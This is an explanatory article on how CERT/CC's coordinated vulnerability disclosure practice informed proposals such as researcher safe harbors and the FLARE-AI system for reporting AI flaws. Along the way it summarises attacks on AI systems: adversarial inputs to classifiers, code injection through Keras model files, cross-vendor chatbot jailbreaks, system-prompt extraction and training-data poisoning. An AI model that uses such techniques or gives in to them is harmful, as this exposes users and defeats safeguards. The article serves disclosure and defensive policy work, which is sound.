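# How CERT/CC's vulnerability disclosure model shaped proposals for reporting AI flaws

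## CERT/CC's disclosure model and its first AI cases

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. Since 1988 it has taken in reports of software security flaws, passed them to the companies that can fix the flaws, and told the public. In this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the person who finds a flaw, the vendors whose products contain it and sometimes a coordinator such as CERT/CC share what they know and fix the flaw by the time anyone publishes it. Since 2024, researchers outside the AI companies have borrowed from CVD in proposing ways to report flaws in AI systems. CERT/CC has itself published on AI flaws since 2020, and some of those cases fit the software model much better than others.

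### The problem and the process

CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, the introduction to its online handbook, reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions that anyone who knows of a vulnerability should keep asking: "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it, gives them some time, and then tells everyone. Telling everyone at once gives attackers a method before users have a patch, while telling no one leaves users exposed to a flaw that somebody else may already have found. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) judged neither extreme socially optimal in the first edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The bug bounty company HackerOne reprinted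 the passage in *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed image file makes a popular decoding library run an attacker's code. One company maintains the library, and a dozen printer and camera makers have built it into their products. The researcher can write to the company directly. If she wants help, she can fill in CERT/CC's reporting form, and the case follows a sequence that CERT/CC lays out for reporters and vendors.

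Analysts first try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They turn away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time. If they accept this one, they contact the library's maker and plan a publication date, with the details under embargo until then. The maker can log in to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the web platform where CERT/CC runs its cases, to read the report and check whether it is accurate. The maker then writes a patch, which CERT/CC helps test if necessary. Where possible, CERT/CC and the maker pass the patch privately to the printer and camera makers, the "downstream" vendors, so they can update their products before attackers learn of the flaw. A week or two before the publication date, CERT/CC sends the maker and the researcher a draft of its advisory, called a vulnerability note, for comment. On the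 publication date, CERT/CC may publish the note, and the maker, the researcher or both typically publish their own advisories.

CERT/CC ultimately decides what appears on its own site and when, but the researcher still owns the information and may publish it at any time.

A coordinator adds little when there is only one vendor and it responds, but is useful when there are many vendors or one doesn't reply. Our researcher probably doesn't know which cameras contain the library. CERT/CC shares reports before publication with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. It sometimes also shares them with operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk. If the library's maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream vendors itself, sends the maker a reminder and publishes anyway.

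### The 45-day deadline

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the date for that last step at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule in almost the same words on a security mailing list in October 2000. Its instructions for reporters count the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor instead, but this should make little difference because CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as it practically can.

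CERT/CC sets a deadline even when no fix is ready because, in its experience, other people keep finding and publishing the same kinds of flaws, often with working attack code, before vendors have had a fair chance to respond. Finders who see no responsible route to publication also tend to conclude that they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act. A deadline known in advance gives them a reason to wait. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organization and that a shorter period would not speed anything up.

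The disclosure deadline is flexible. It is shorter when there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and longer when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives the normal industry range as 45 to 90 days and advises both sides to treat any stated deadline as the start of a negotiation.

### CVE identifiers and the definition of a vulnerability

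Publication also gives a flaw an identifier that others can look up. The nonprofit MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue with US government funding, and each entry has an ID such as CVE-2017-9788. MITRE lets other organizations, including CERT/CC, assign these IDs. CERT/CC prefers that vendors with the same authority assign IDs to flaws in their own products, and assigns them itself when no vendor can or will.

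Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws with a CVE ID, and that officials usually read a federal order to patch "all known vulnerabilities" as meaning the ones in that database. Commercial scanning tools tend to work from the same IDs, so a real flaw without one can be missing from every list of things to fix. Vulnerability notes are more flexible because a single note may cover several CVE IDs or a problem that falls outside the CVE program.

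Spring and colleagues quote CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of an explicit or ...". Under this definition, a design decision, a configuration or a change in the environment can create a vulnerability even if there is no bug. Because the policy can be implicit, it may include what users reasonably take for granted about a product. But the definition covers only security policies. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to a person who asked in good faith has clearly failed, but it is hard to say whose security policy it violated. The later AI proposals use the wider term "flaws", which includes safety failures of this sort.

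### A vulnerability with no vendor

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163, which concerns a common way of building AI systems and not a flaw in any particular product. Its subject is classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes: this photograph shows this person, this sound is this word. To train one, a developer looks for parameters θ that make the program's errors small on average. Formally, the aim is

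θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L( f(θ, x), y ) ]

where x is an input in numerical form, y its correct label, f the function that the program computes, L a measure of how wrong an answer is, and E the average over inputs and labels. For a neural network the true minimum is usually out of computational reach. Developers settle for a good-enough set of parameters, and they commonly find it by gradient descent, which adjusts θ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error.

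An attacker can exploit the vulnerability by changing an input very slightly so that the trained network gives it a completely different label. Low average error does not protect against this, because the attacker does not pick average inputs. CERT/CC's examples include eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer and stickers on a road surface that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. The attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

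One of the handbook's two questions is whom to notify. CERT/CC considers the candidates under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?" The people who first described gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not fix products already in use. Developers whose products rely on the method could act, but outsiders have no easy way to identify them because vendors seldom say which algorithms their products use. CERT/CC therefore notified nobody, and the part of the note that normally lists vendors' names and replies contains only a sentence explaining that the advisory is generic.

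Advising people how to respond was also difficult, because CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers include manipulated examples in the training data. This makes attacks considerably harder without ruling them out. It also recommended the usual layers of defense around any piece of software. In 2004, CERT/CC had caused a stir by advising people to use a different browser while the most popular one had a security flaw, but it had no alternative to gradient descent to recommend.

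Software products had shared flaws before. Every product that implements a communications protocol such as Bluetooth inherits the protocol's flaws, but these are manageable because a standards body is responsible for the protocol and can change it. Weak cryptographic algorithms are a closer match to AI flaws, and one of them, the MD5 hash function, has a CVE entry. But Spring and colleagues thought the last such case was probably in 2008, so the people who manage vulnerabilities had very little recent practice with flaws in algorithms.

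VU#425163 was an unusual case of coordinated disclosure. Academics had been publishing on such attacks for more than a decade, so there was no secret to keep, no embargo and nothing to negotiate. The note served to tell the people who buy and run these systems about a result researchers already knew. Three of the note's four authors also wrote the paper by Spring and colleagues, which starts from the same problem. They saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who study flaws in machine learning and the people who operate it, and asked, as a thought experiment, whether giving such flaws CVE IDs would open one.

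CERT/CC's guide concludes that the traditional model, which assumes a product's vendor is best placed to fix it, may not suit at least some AI problems. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* adds that, in conversations with the AI community, it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. Both points seem right, but VU#425163 is an extreme case. The later notes do name vendors and present a different kind of problem.

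### The AI incident response team

The Software Engineering Institute announced the Artificial Intelligence Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) on 28 November 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team researches, analyzes and responds to threats and incidents involving AI. People who find a vulnerability in an AI system report it through the same web form that CERT/CC uses for all other vulnerabilities.

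Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described the team's first months at the RSA security conference in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team had been fully operational since October 2023, concentrated on systems of interest to defense and national security, and adopted its rules of engagement from ordinary incident response. Their first lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. They considered the existing processes mature and wanted to extend them to AI. But they said that the complexity of AI systems makes triage (the first sorting of reports) and diagnosis harder, and that the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet ready. McIlvenny guessed that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

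That first lesson may reflect what the team counted. McIlvenny listed traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses to adversarial machine learning, and flaws that lead to combined cyber and AI attacks. AI problems in a security team's caseload are likely to look like security problems. The dangerous medical answer, which involves no attacker, does not clearly fit any of these categories.

### When the vendor disagrees

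A case from the same months depended on the word "implicit" in CERT/CC's definition. Keras is a programming interface for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. A Keras model can contain a "Lambda layer", a piece of arbitrary Python code, and older versions of Keras may run that code when somebody loads the model. An attacker could take a popular model, add malicious code, and redistribute it. CERT/CC notified Google on 10 January 2024, according to the vendor record in CERT/CC's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). Google's position was that this behavior was not a vulnerability. TensorFlow's documentation already warned that models are in effect programs and that using an untrusted model is the same as running untrusted code.

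Google had written down that explicit policy, but CERT/CC pointed to an implicit one. Many newcomers download ready-made models from public hubs such as Hugging Face and may well assume that a model will only compute predictions. CERT/CC published its note on 16 April, 97 days after notifying Google. It assigned the flaw a CVE ID so that users could act on it by upgrading to version 2.13 or later. The note records Google as "Not Affected" and gives its reasons.

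CERT/CC seems to have been right in this argument. Since version 2.13, Keras has refused by default to load such code from models in its newest file format, which suggests that a warning in the documentation was not enough. The CVE program's rules, as Spring and colleagues quoted them in 2020, also allow for this outcome. Anything a product's owner calls a vulnerability counts as one, but the owner's denial does not settle the matter.

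The Keras flaw was in ordinary software with version numbers. It is less clear how to handle a weakness in the way a model responds. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that CVE IDs should go to frameworks and applications, not models. It says many supposed attacks on models, including those that use Lambda layers, are attacks on the frameworks and file formats around them. When a cleverly worded prompt gets past a model's restrictions, NVIDIA holds that the model is applying its parameters as trained and that the application failed by not catching the hostile input.

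CERT/CC has nevertheless coordinated a case of just that type. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) concerns ways around the safety restrictions of several companies' chatbots. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days, close to the standard period, and X had 17. Notifying seven companies of one weakness is the work a coordinator exists to do, and a lone finder would have struggled to do it.

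The note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which considered the problem a traditional jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) rather than an architectural vulnerability. For each of the other six vendors, CERT/CC reports that it has received no statement. Yet elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services. Perhaps some of them replied but did not want their statements published. A user of one of these chatbots cannot learn from the note whether that service has changed, whereas a Keras user can check a version number.

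The range of cases has kept widening. CERT/CC's *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (November 2025) describes how Retell AI offers voice agents with more permissions than they should have, which attackers could use for mass phishing and misinformation. AI developers' role in the system has grown more slowly. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the vulnerability response branch at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

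Reports of AI flaws often go to only one company. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026), McIlvenny observed that someone who finds a problem in one model is not checking whether all the other vendors share it. VINCE now also accepts reports from FLARE-AI, a public reporting system for AI flaws, and CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review them to decide which other developers and vendors to notify.

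## The 2024 safe-harbor letter and legal protection for AI researchers

CERT/CC's process begins when somebody has a flaw to report. Software researchers can often find flaws privately by running a program on their own machines. But testing a commercial chatbot usually requires an account on the company's servers, and the company can close that account or sue the tester for breaking its terms of service. In March 2024, a group of researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to close good-faith testers' accounts or sue them.

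### The letter and its evidence

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the letter's companion paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, makes the detailed case for the letter. "Red teaming" here means attacking a released system to find its flaws. Most of the paper's 23 authors worked at American universities. The letter's signatories included the journalist Julia Angwin and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). They appealed to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the companion paper's authors, later put the number of signatories at over 350 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

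The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that uncovers safety flaws, such as writing jailbreaks. Companies enforced these terms unevenly. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

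They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors. After he reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or refund. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts.

The evidence that such cases deterred other people is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or sharing results only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because they could download them and had no account to lose. The authors admitted that their sample was skewed because it left out everyone who had decided against doing such research, so they may have understated the problem.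 But they also gave no count of abandoned projects, which later hurt their case.

They compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explains enforcement to the user? | Appeals process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, some safety research | No | Yes |
| Google | None | In part | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's discretion | No | No |
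| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Meta | Some security and privacy research, at the company's discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but the usage policy permits stress testing if testers report violations | No | No |

OpenAI made the clearest concession before the letter was public, adding "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after reading an early draft of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming." The paper still describes the safe harbor's scope as ambiguous.

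### A promise not to sue

The authors worried most about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to bring a DMCA claim against a good-faith researcher and to treat her work as authorized under the anti-hacking law. It would waive any terms of its own that forbid the testing, but only for the research. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

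In return she would test only the systems in scope and avoid disrupting them or invading anyone's privacy. If she came across other people's data, she would stop, report it and delete her copies. She would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

These duties come almost unchanged from the disclosure policies that companies already had for security research. The proposal broadens what researchers may look for by extending the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of good-faith security research to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy disallows. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce hate speech to document the weakness would then have the same protection as a security researcher who finds a way into other people's accounts.

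Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, which would let a company withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues called removing this power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Under their proposal, a researcher whose conduct was disputed would have to justify it afterwards, in court if necessary. But no company can promise immunity from prosecution. Deliberately making a model produce certain images is a crime in some places whatever the motive, and Longpre and colleagues asked governments to address that risk.

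An intermediary like CERT/CC could not have provided this legal protection, because only the company can waive its own terms. But a researcher who relies on the safe harbor risks losing that protection if she publishes before the agreed period ends, whereas one who reports through CERT/CC may publish whenever she likes. The agreed period is usually 90 days, twice CERT/CC's 45.

### A promise to keep accounts open

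A company that has promised not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, so "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes a separate technical safe harbor. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. The paper outlines two ways to run this and suggests that a combination might work best.

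One proposal in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" was to let outside organizations approve researchers in advance. A university or nonprofit would give researchers access to the company's system through its own keys, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in social media research, as the go-between for Meta's user data. Since a company that picks its own partners can leave out its critics, the paper proposed that the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners.

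The alternative is to review suspensions afterward. Researchers would register their projects beforehand, listing their affiliations, their timeline and the sensitive topics they expected to cover. When the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, that the violations matched the stated project and that she had followed the disclosure rules. Researchers who were suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and might expect an answer within 30 days.

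The proposal includes an intermediary to vouch for the researcher, but no one in it has CERT/CC's job of working out which other companies share a flaw and telling them.

### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues argued that the protection depends on what a person does, not on whether he says he is a researcher. They were responding to the objection that someone who wants help making a weapon could claim to be one. Anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules would fail the later examination and have no more protection than before.

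This seems right for lawsuits, since courts judge conduct after the event anyway, and it is hard to see how a malicious user gains from a promise he cannot rely on. It is less convincing for account suspensions. A company suspends an account partly to stop activity in progress, and the model may have given its answer by the time anyone reviews the case. Registration and institutional vetting deal with much of this problem, but they disadvantage people outside institutions. Southen, the paper's main example, is listed among its authors with no affiliation, so he would probably fail the check for a recognized institution and need a partner organization to vouch for him.

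In their June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues wrote that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong. Some adversaries will find some of the flaws, but more testing and publication could still add risk. The original paper was more careful, conceding that others might weigh the risks differently and that the question needed more empirical study.

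The same memo argues that few leading AI companies had lived up to their July 2023 White House pledge to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. It reports that some companies liked the safe-harbor idea, but many of their legal teams were wary of offering protection that no law required. Several said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The memo therefore asks Congress to extend a Defense Department bug bounty from security vulnerabilities to unsafe model behavior, and to include generative AI in a proposed safe harbor for social media research.

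### The copyright exemption

A federal decision on a legal exemption for AI research was already pending. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt specific uses from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already had such an exemption. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI, and the Hacking Policy Council, HackerOne and others asked that the proposed exemption also cover research on other harmful outputs. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre supported the request, as did Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section.

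In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the proposed exemption because the research probably did not violate section 1201 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Supporters had named three kinds of technical lock: account requirements, limits on the number of requests, and the guardrails that stop a model from giving harmful answers. The Register found that opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban does not circumvent anything, and that researchers can deal with request limits by techniques such as slowing down. Guardrails do not work as locks, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets past them and, as far as the evidence showed, a system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. The obstacle for researchers was the companies' terms of service, which a copyright exemption cannot waive.

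The Register was also unimpressed by the evidence that section 1201 deterred research. One study had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. She accepted this as some evidence that account controls hinder research, but saw no sign that the researchers would have evaded the controls if section 1201 had allowed it. She noted that the safe-harbor paper gave no specific example of a project the law had stopped. She also worried that an unnecessary exemption might imply that similar work outside it was illegal.

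The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these decisions, agreed with the Register about accounts and request limits. It disagreed about one use of jailbreaks, because it thought that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives it) would be circumventing a lock. It also gave weight to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. The Librarian nevertheless adopted the Register's recommendation in full. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

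The decision went against the letter's proponents, but it mostly supports their diagnosis that the obstacle is the contract and that the company can remove it. The decision also suggests that the promised waiver of DMCA claims protects researchers less than it appeared to, because a company would probably struggle to win such a claim. The waiver of the terms of service matters much more, as does the promise about the anti-hacking law, which Klyman and colleagues had said a copyright exemption would not affect.

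The Register invited AI researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. The petition period for the next round closed in August 2026, and supporters of the ten proposed classes of exemption have until 7 December to file their first evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

### State AI laws

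State legislators have written rules for the largest AI developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Unlike the letter, the review concerns researchers who use a model to test someone else's computer system with the owner's permission. None of the bills makes these researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor.

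Disclose.io is concerned that the bills give developers a reason to refuse researchers' requests. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner agreed to the access. Connecticut's law handles this better because it counts only unauthorized access as a cyberattack, but even there, nothing prevents a developer from treating an authorized test as misuse.

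The reviewers call this an inference, and it is fairly speculative. The bills concern disasters. Most that mention cyberattacks set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers were also refusing requests that looked like hacking before anyone drafted these bills. But the company still makes the decision, as it does for researchers who test the model itself.

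### An evaluator's own rules

Evaluators can at least set their own obligations to the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. The nonprofit Transluce wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, to meet that requirement.

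Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do real harm with it, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. This covers ordinary security holes and a small minority of failures in a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak that works for almost any request. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. If other companies' systems may share the vulnerability, Transluce may tell those companies too.

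Most of what Transluce finds belongs to its other category, behavioral flaws, such as flattery of users, manipulation and poor handling of mental health. Transluce does not promise developers advance notice of these flaws and decides case by case. It considers whether the developer could fix the flaw and is likely to do so in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. Disclosing that a chatbot flatters users gives attackers very little help and may help users choose a better one.

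Transluce uses the prospect of a fix to decide whether the developer should hear about a flaw first, whereas CERT/CC's deadline applies with or without a fix. By Transluce's test, CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent did not describe a security vulnerability, because nobody had a specific fix. That seems sensible, since a private warning would have achieved nothing.

The policy's exceptions let Transluce hold back details that would mainly help attackers, and some of its attack prompts so that it can later check whether a fix works. When Transluce accepts privileged access under a nondisclosure agreement, the agreement may override the policy, so Transluce is freest to publish when it has no contract with the company. It may also give no advance notice to a developer that has retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. That gives companies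 a practical reason to adopt such a policy, although withholding notice would harm users as well as the developer.

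## The 2025 flaw disclosure paper and the FLARE-AI reporting system

Researchers who no longer fear lawsuits or account suspensions still have to decide whether a finding counts as a flaw and whom to report it to. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed rules for this in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A larger group took up the idea in the 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", and several of its authors later built the FLARE-AI reporting system.

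### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, published by AI Village, which hosts AI hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, Sven Cattell described the 2024 proposal as the minimum changes he thought necessary to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. He acknowledged that nobody had tested the proposed process yet.

The CVE program covers only weaknesses that somebody can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which excludes many reports of bias. Cattell and colleagues instead define a flaw as any unexpected model behavior beyond the model's stated intent and scope. A developer would state the intent and scope in a model card, a public document describing what the model is for and how well it works. For example, the developer might promise that generated images will be free of demographic bias, or that a malware detector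 will wrongly flag only one harmless file in a thousand. The card would also list known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year.

The same behavior can therefore be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another, which gives developers a reason to promise very little. To counter this, the proposal includes a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never mentioned it. Cattell and colleagues did not settle how many people would be enough.

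Everyone expects AI models to make mistakes, so not every error is a reportable flaw. A developer learns almost nothing from one spam email that slips through a filter, but a repeatable way of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are unacceptable even once. Under the proposal, a finder would submit a set of inputs together with the outputs that the model should not have given, and the developer could reject the report if the samples were unrepresentative.

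The finder could then appeal to an independent panel. The CVE program and the bug bounty platforms already have dispute processes, but Cattell and colleagues made the panel central because an AI developer is often the only party with the data needed to settle a dispute. The panel could examine confidential data that the finder was not allowed to see.

### The trial at DEF CON 32

The organizers tested the framework over two days at DEF CON in August 2024. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, running alongside WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

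The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage. Many participants had brought a single prompt that made the model misbehave, much as they would prove a software vulnerability with one working exploit, but the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. During the first day they began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants then submitted so many easily produced jailbreaks that by evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer, annoyed by the changes, later built broader demonstrations and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out.

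A policy researcher noticed that OLMo's model card seemed to support every common use, including legal advice. OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think the change makes harm much less likely among responsible users, and they cite two incidents in which lawyers filed briefs containing cases a chatbot had made up.

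This seems optimistic. Few people who ask a chatbot a legal question will have read its model card, and the model itself had not changed. If a flaw is defined as a departure from the documentation, a developer can remove the flaw by editing the documentation. Google made a similar argument in the Keras case when it pointed to its written warning about untrusted models.

The trial also left out the safeguard that Cattell and colleagues considered most important, their plan for independent experts to settle disputes. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, and volunteers helped participants make their case. The event did not settle how long a finder should wait before publishing. Judging took a lot of work, and McGregor and colleagues compared each report to a small peer review. They doubted that the event would have succeeded without face-to-face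 help for participants.

### The 2025 paper's proposals

"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" grew out of a 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation, which is testing by people who have no contract with the AI system's provider. The paper's 34 authors included Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC's parent institute, who also spoke at the workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

In a talk named after the paper, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who found AI flaws tended to tell nobody, email one company, or post on social media before anyone else could claim the discovery. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of the paper by co-authors Longpre and Appel, presents its three proposals: standardized reports, better disclosure programs at AI companies, and a new coordinating body.

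A standardized AI Flaw Report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in wording very close to CERT/CC's, and cites the 2025 paper among its sources for the definition. Its main change is to broaden the violated policy from one about security to one that may concern "safety, security, or other undesirable effects". A chatbot's dangerous medical advice therefore counts as a flaw, even though no attacker is involved. The policy can still be implicit, so a developer cannot stop something from counting as a flaw by rewriting a model card.

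For flaws in a model's outputs, Longpre and Appel recommend that the report say how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Software reports seldom need this, but a language model can answer the same question well one minute and badly the next. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice with probability p each time somebody asks. If the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is

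(1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in 3% of attempts, a single retest will come back clean 97% of the time even if the developer has fixed nothing, so it is weak evidence of a fix. A hundred clean retests in a row would happen only about 5% of the time if the flaw remained. Without a failure rate in the original report, neither the reporter nor the developer knows how much testing is needed to confirm a fix.

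The second proposal is for each company to run a disclosure program with a proper reporting channel. Many companies offer only an email address. Finders could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw. The program would cover safety as well as security and include a safe harbor for researchers who follow its rules. *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, traces the model to the vulnerability disclosure programs that software companies already run. HackerOne sells such programs, so it stands to gain if AI companies adopt them, but it also has relevant experience running them.

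The coordinating body, an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, would take on much of CERT/CC's role. Its main purpose would be to handle transferable flaws, which appear in one AI system and are often present in others. In CERT/CC's usual cases, products share a flaw because they contain the same code or follow the same standard, but the same jailbreak can work on two AI models that different companies trained separately. If one company fixes the problem and the finder publishes, the other company's users are exposed. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set a delay before publication and deal with requests to extend it.

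The Center would notify data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually the public. In Longpre's example of poisoned training data, the warning might have to reach both the data's supplier and companies such as Cursor and Perplexity, whose products use other companies' models. CERT/CC already notifies downstream vendors, so notifying data suppliers is the bigger departure from its model. Finding everyone would be difficult because companies often build AI models into products without telling the public, much as they kept quiet about their algorithms when CERT/CC wrote its 2020 note.

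### A survey of twelve reporting systems

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems. Three allowed anonymous reports, eight had some process for sharing reports with other organizations, and nine offered a route to publication. The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53. Some of the systems compare with FLARE-AI as follows:

| Reporting system | Whose systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
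|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne form) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google (AI vulnerability form) | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd form) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A finder who wanted to warn several developers had to fill in several of these forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that this could take a day or more for a dozen organizations. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and CERT/CC was even less well known.

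CERT/CC's form did include a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. Organizations that receive reports said they urgently need this information, but Google's was the only other form with such a question.

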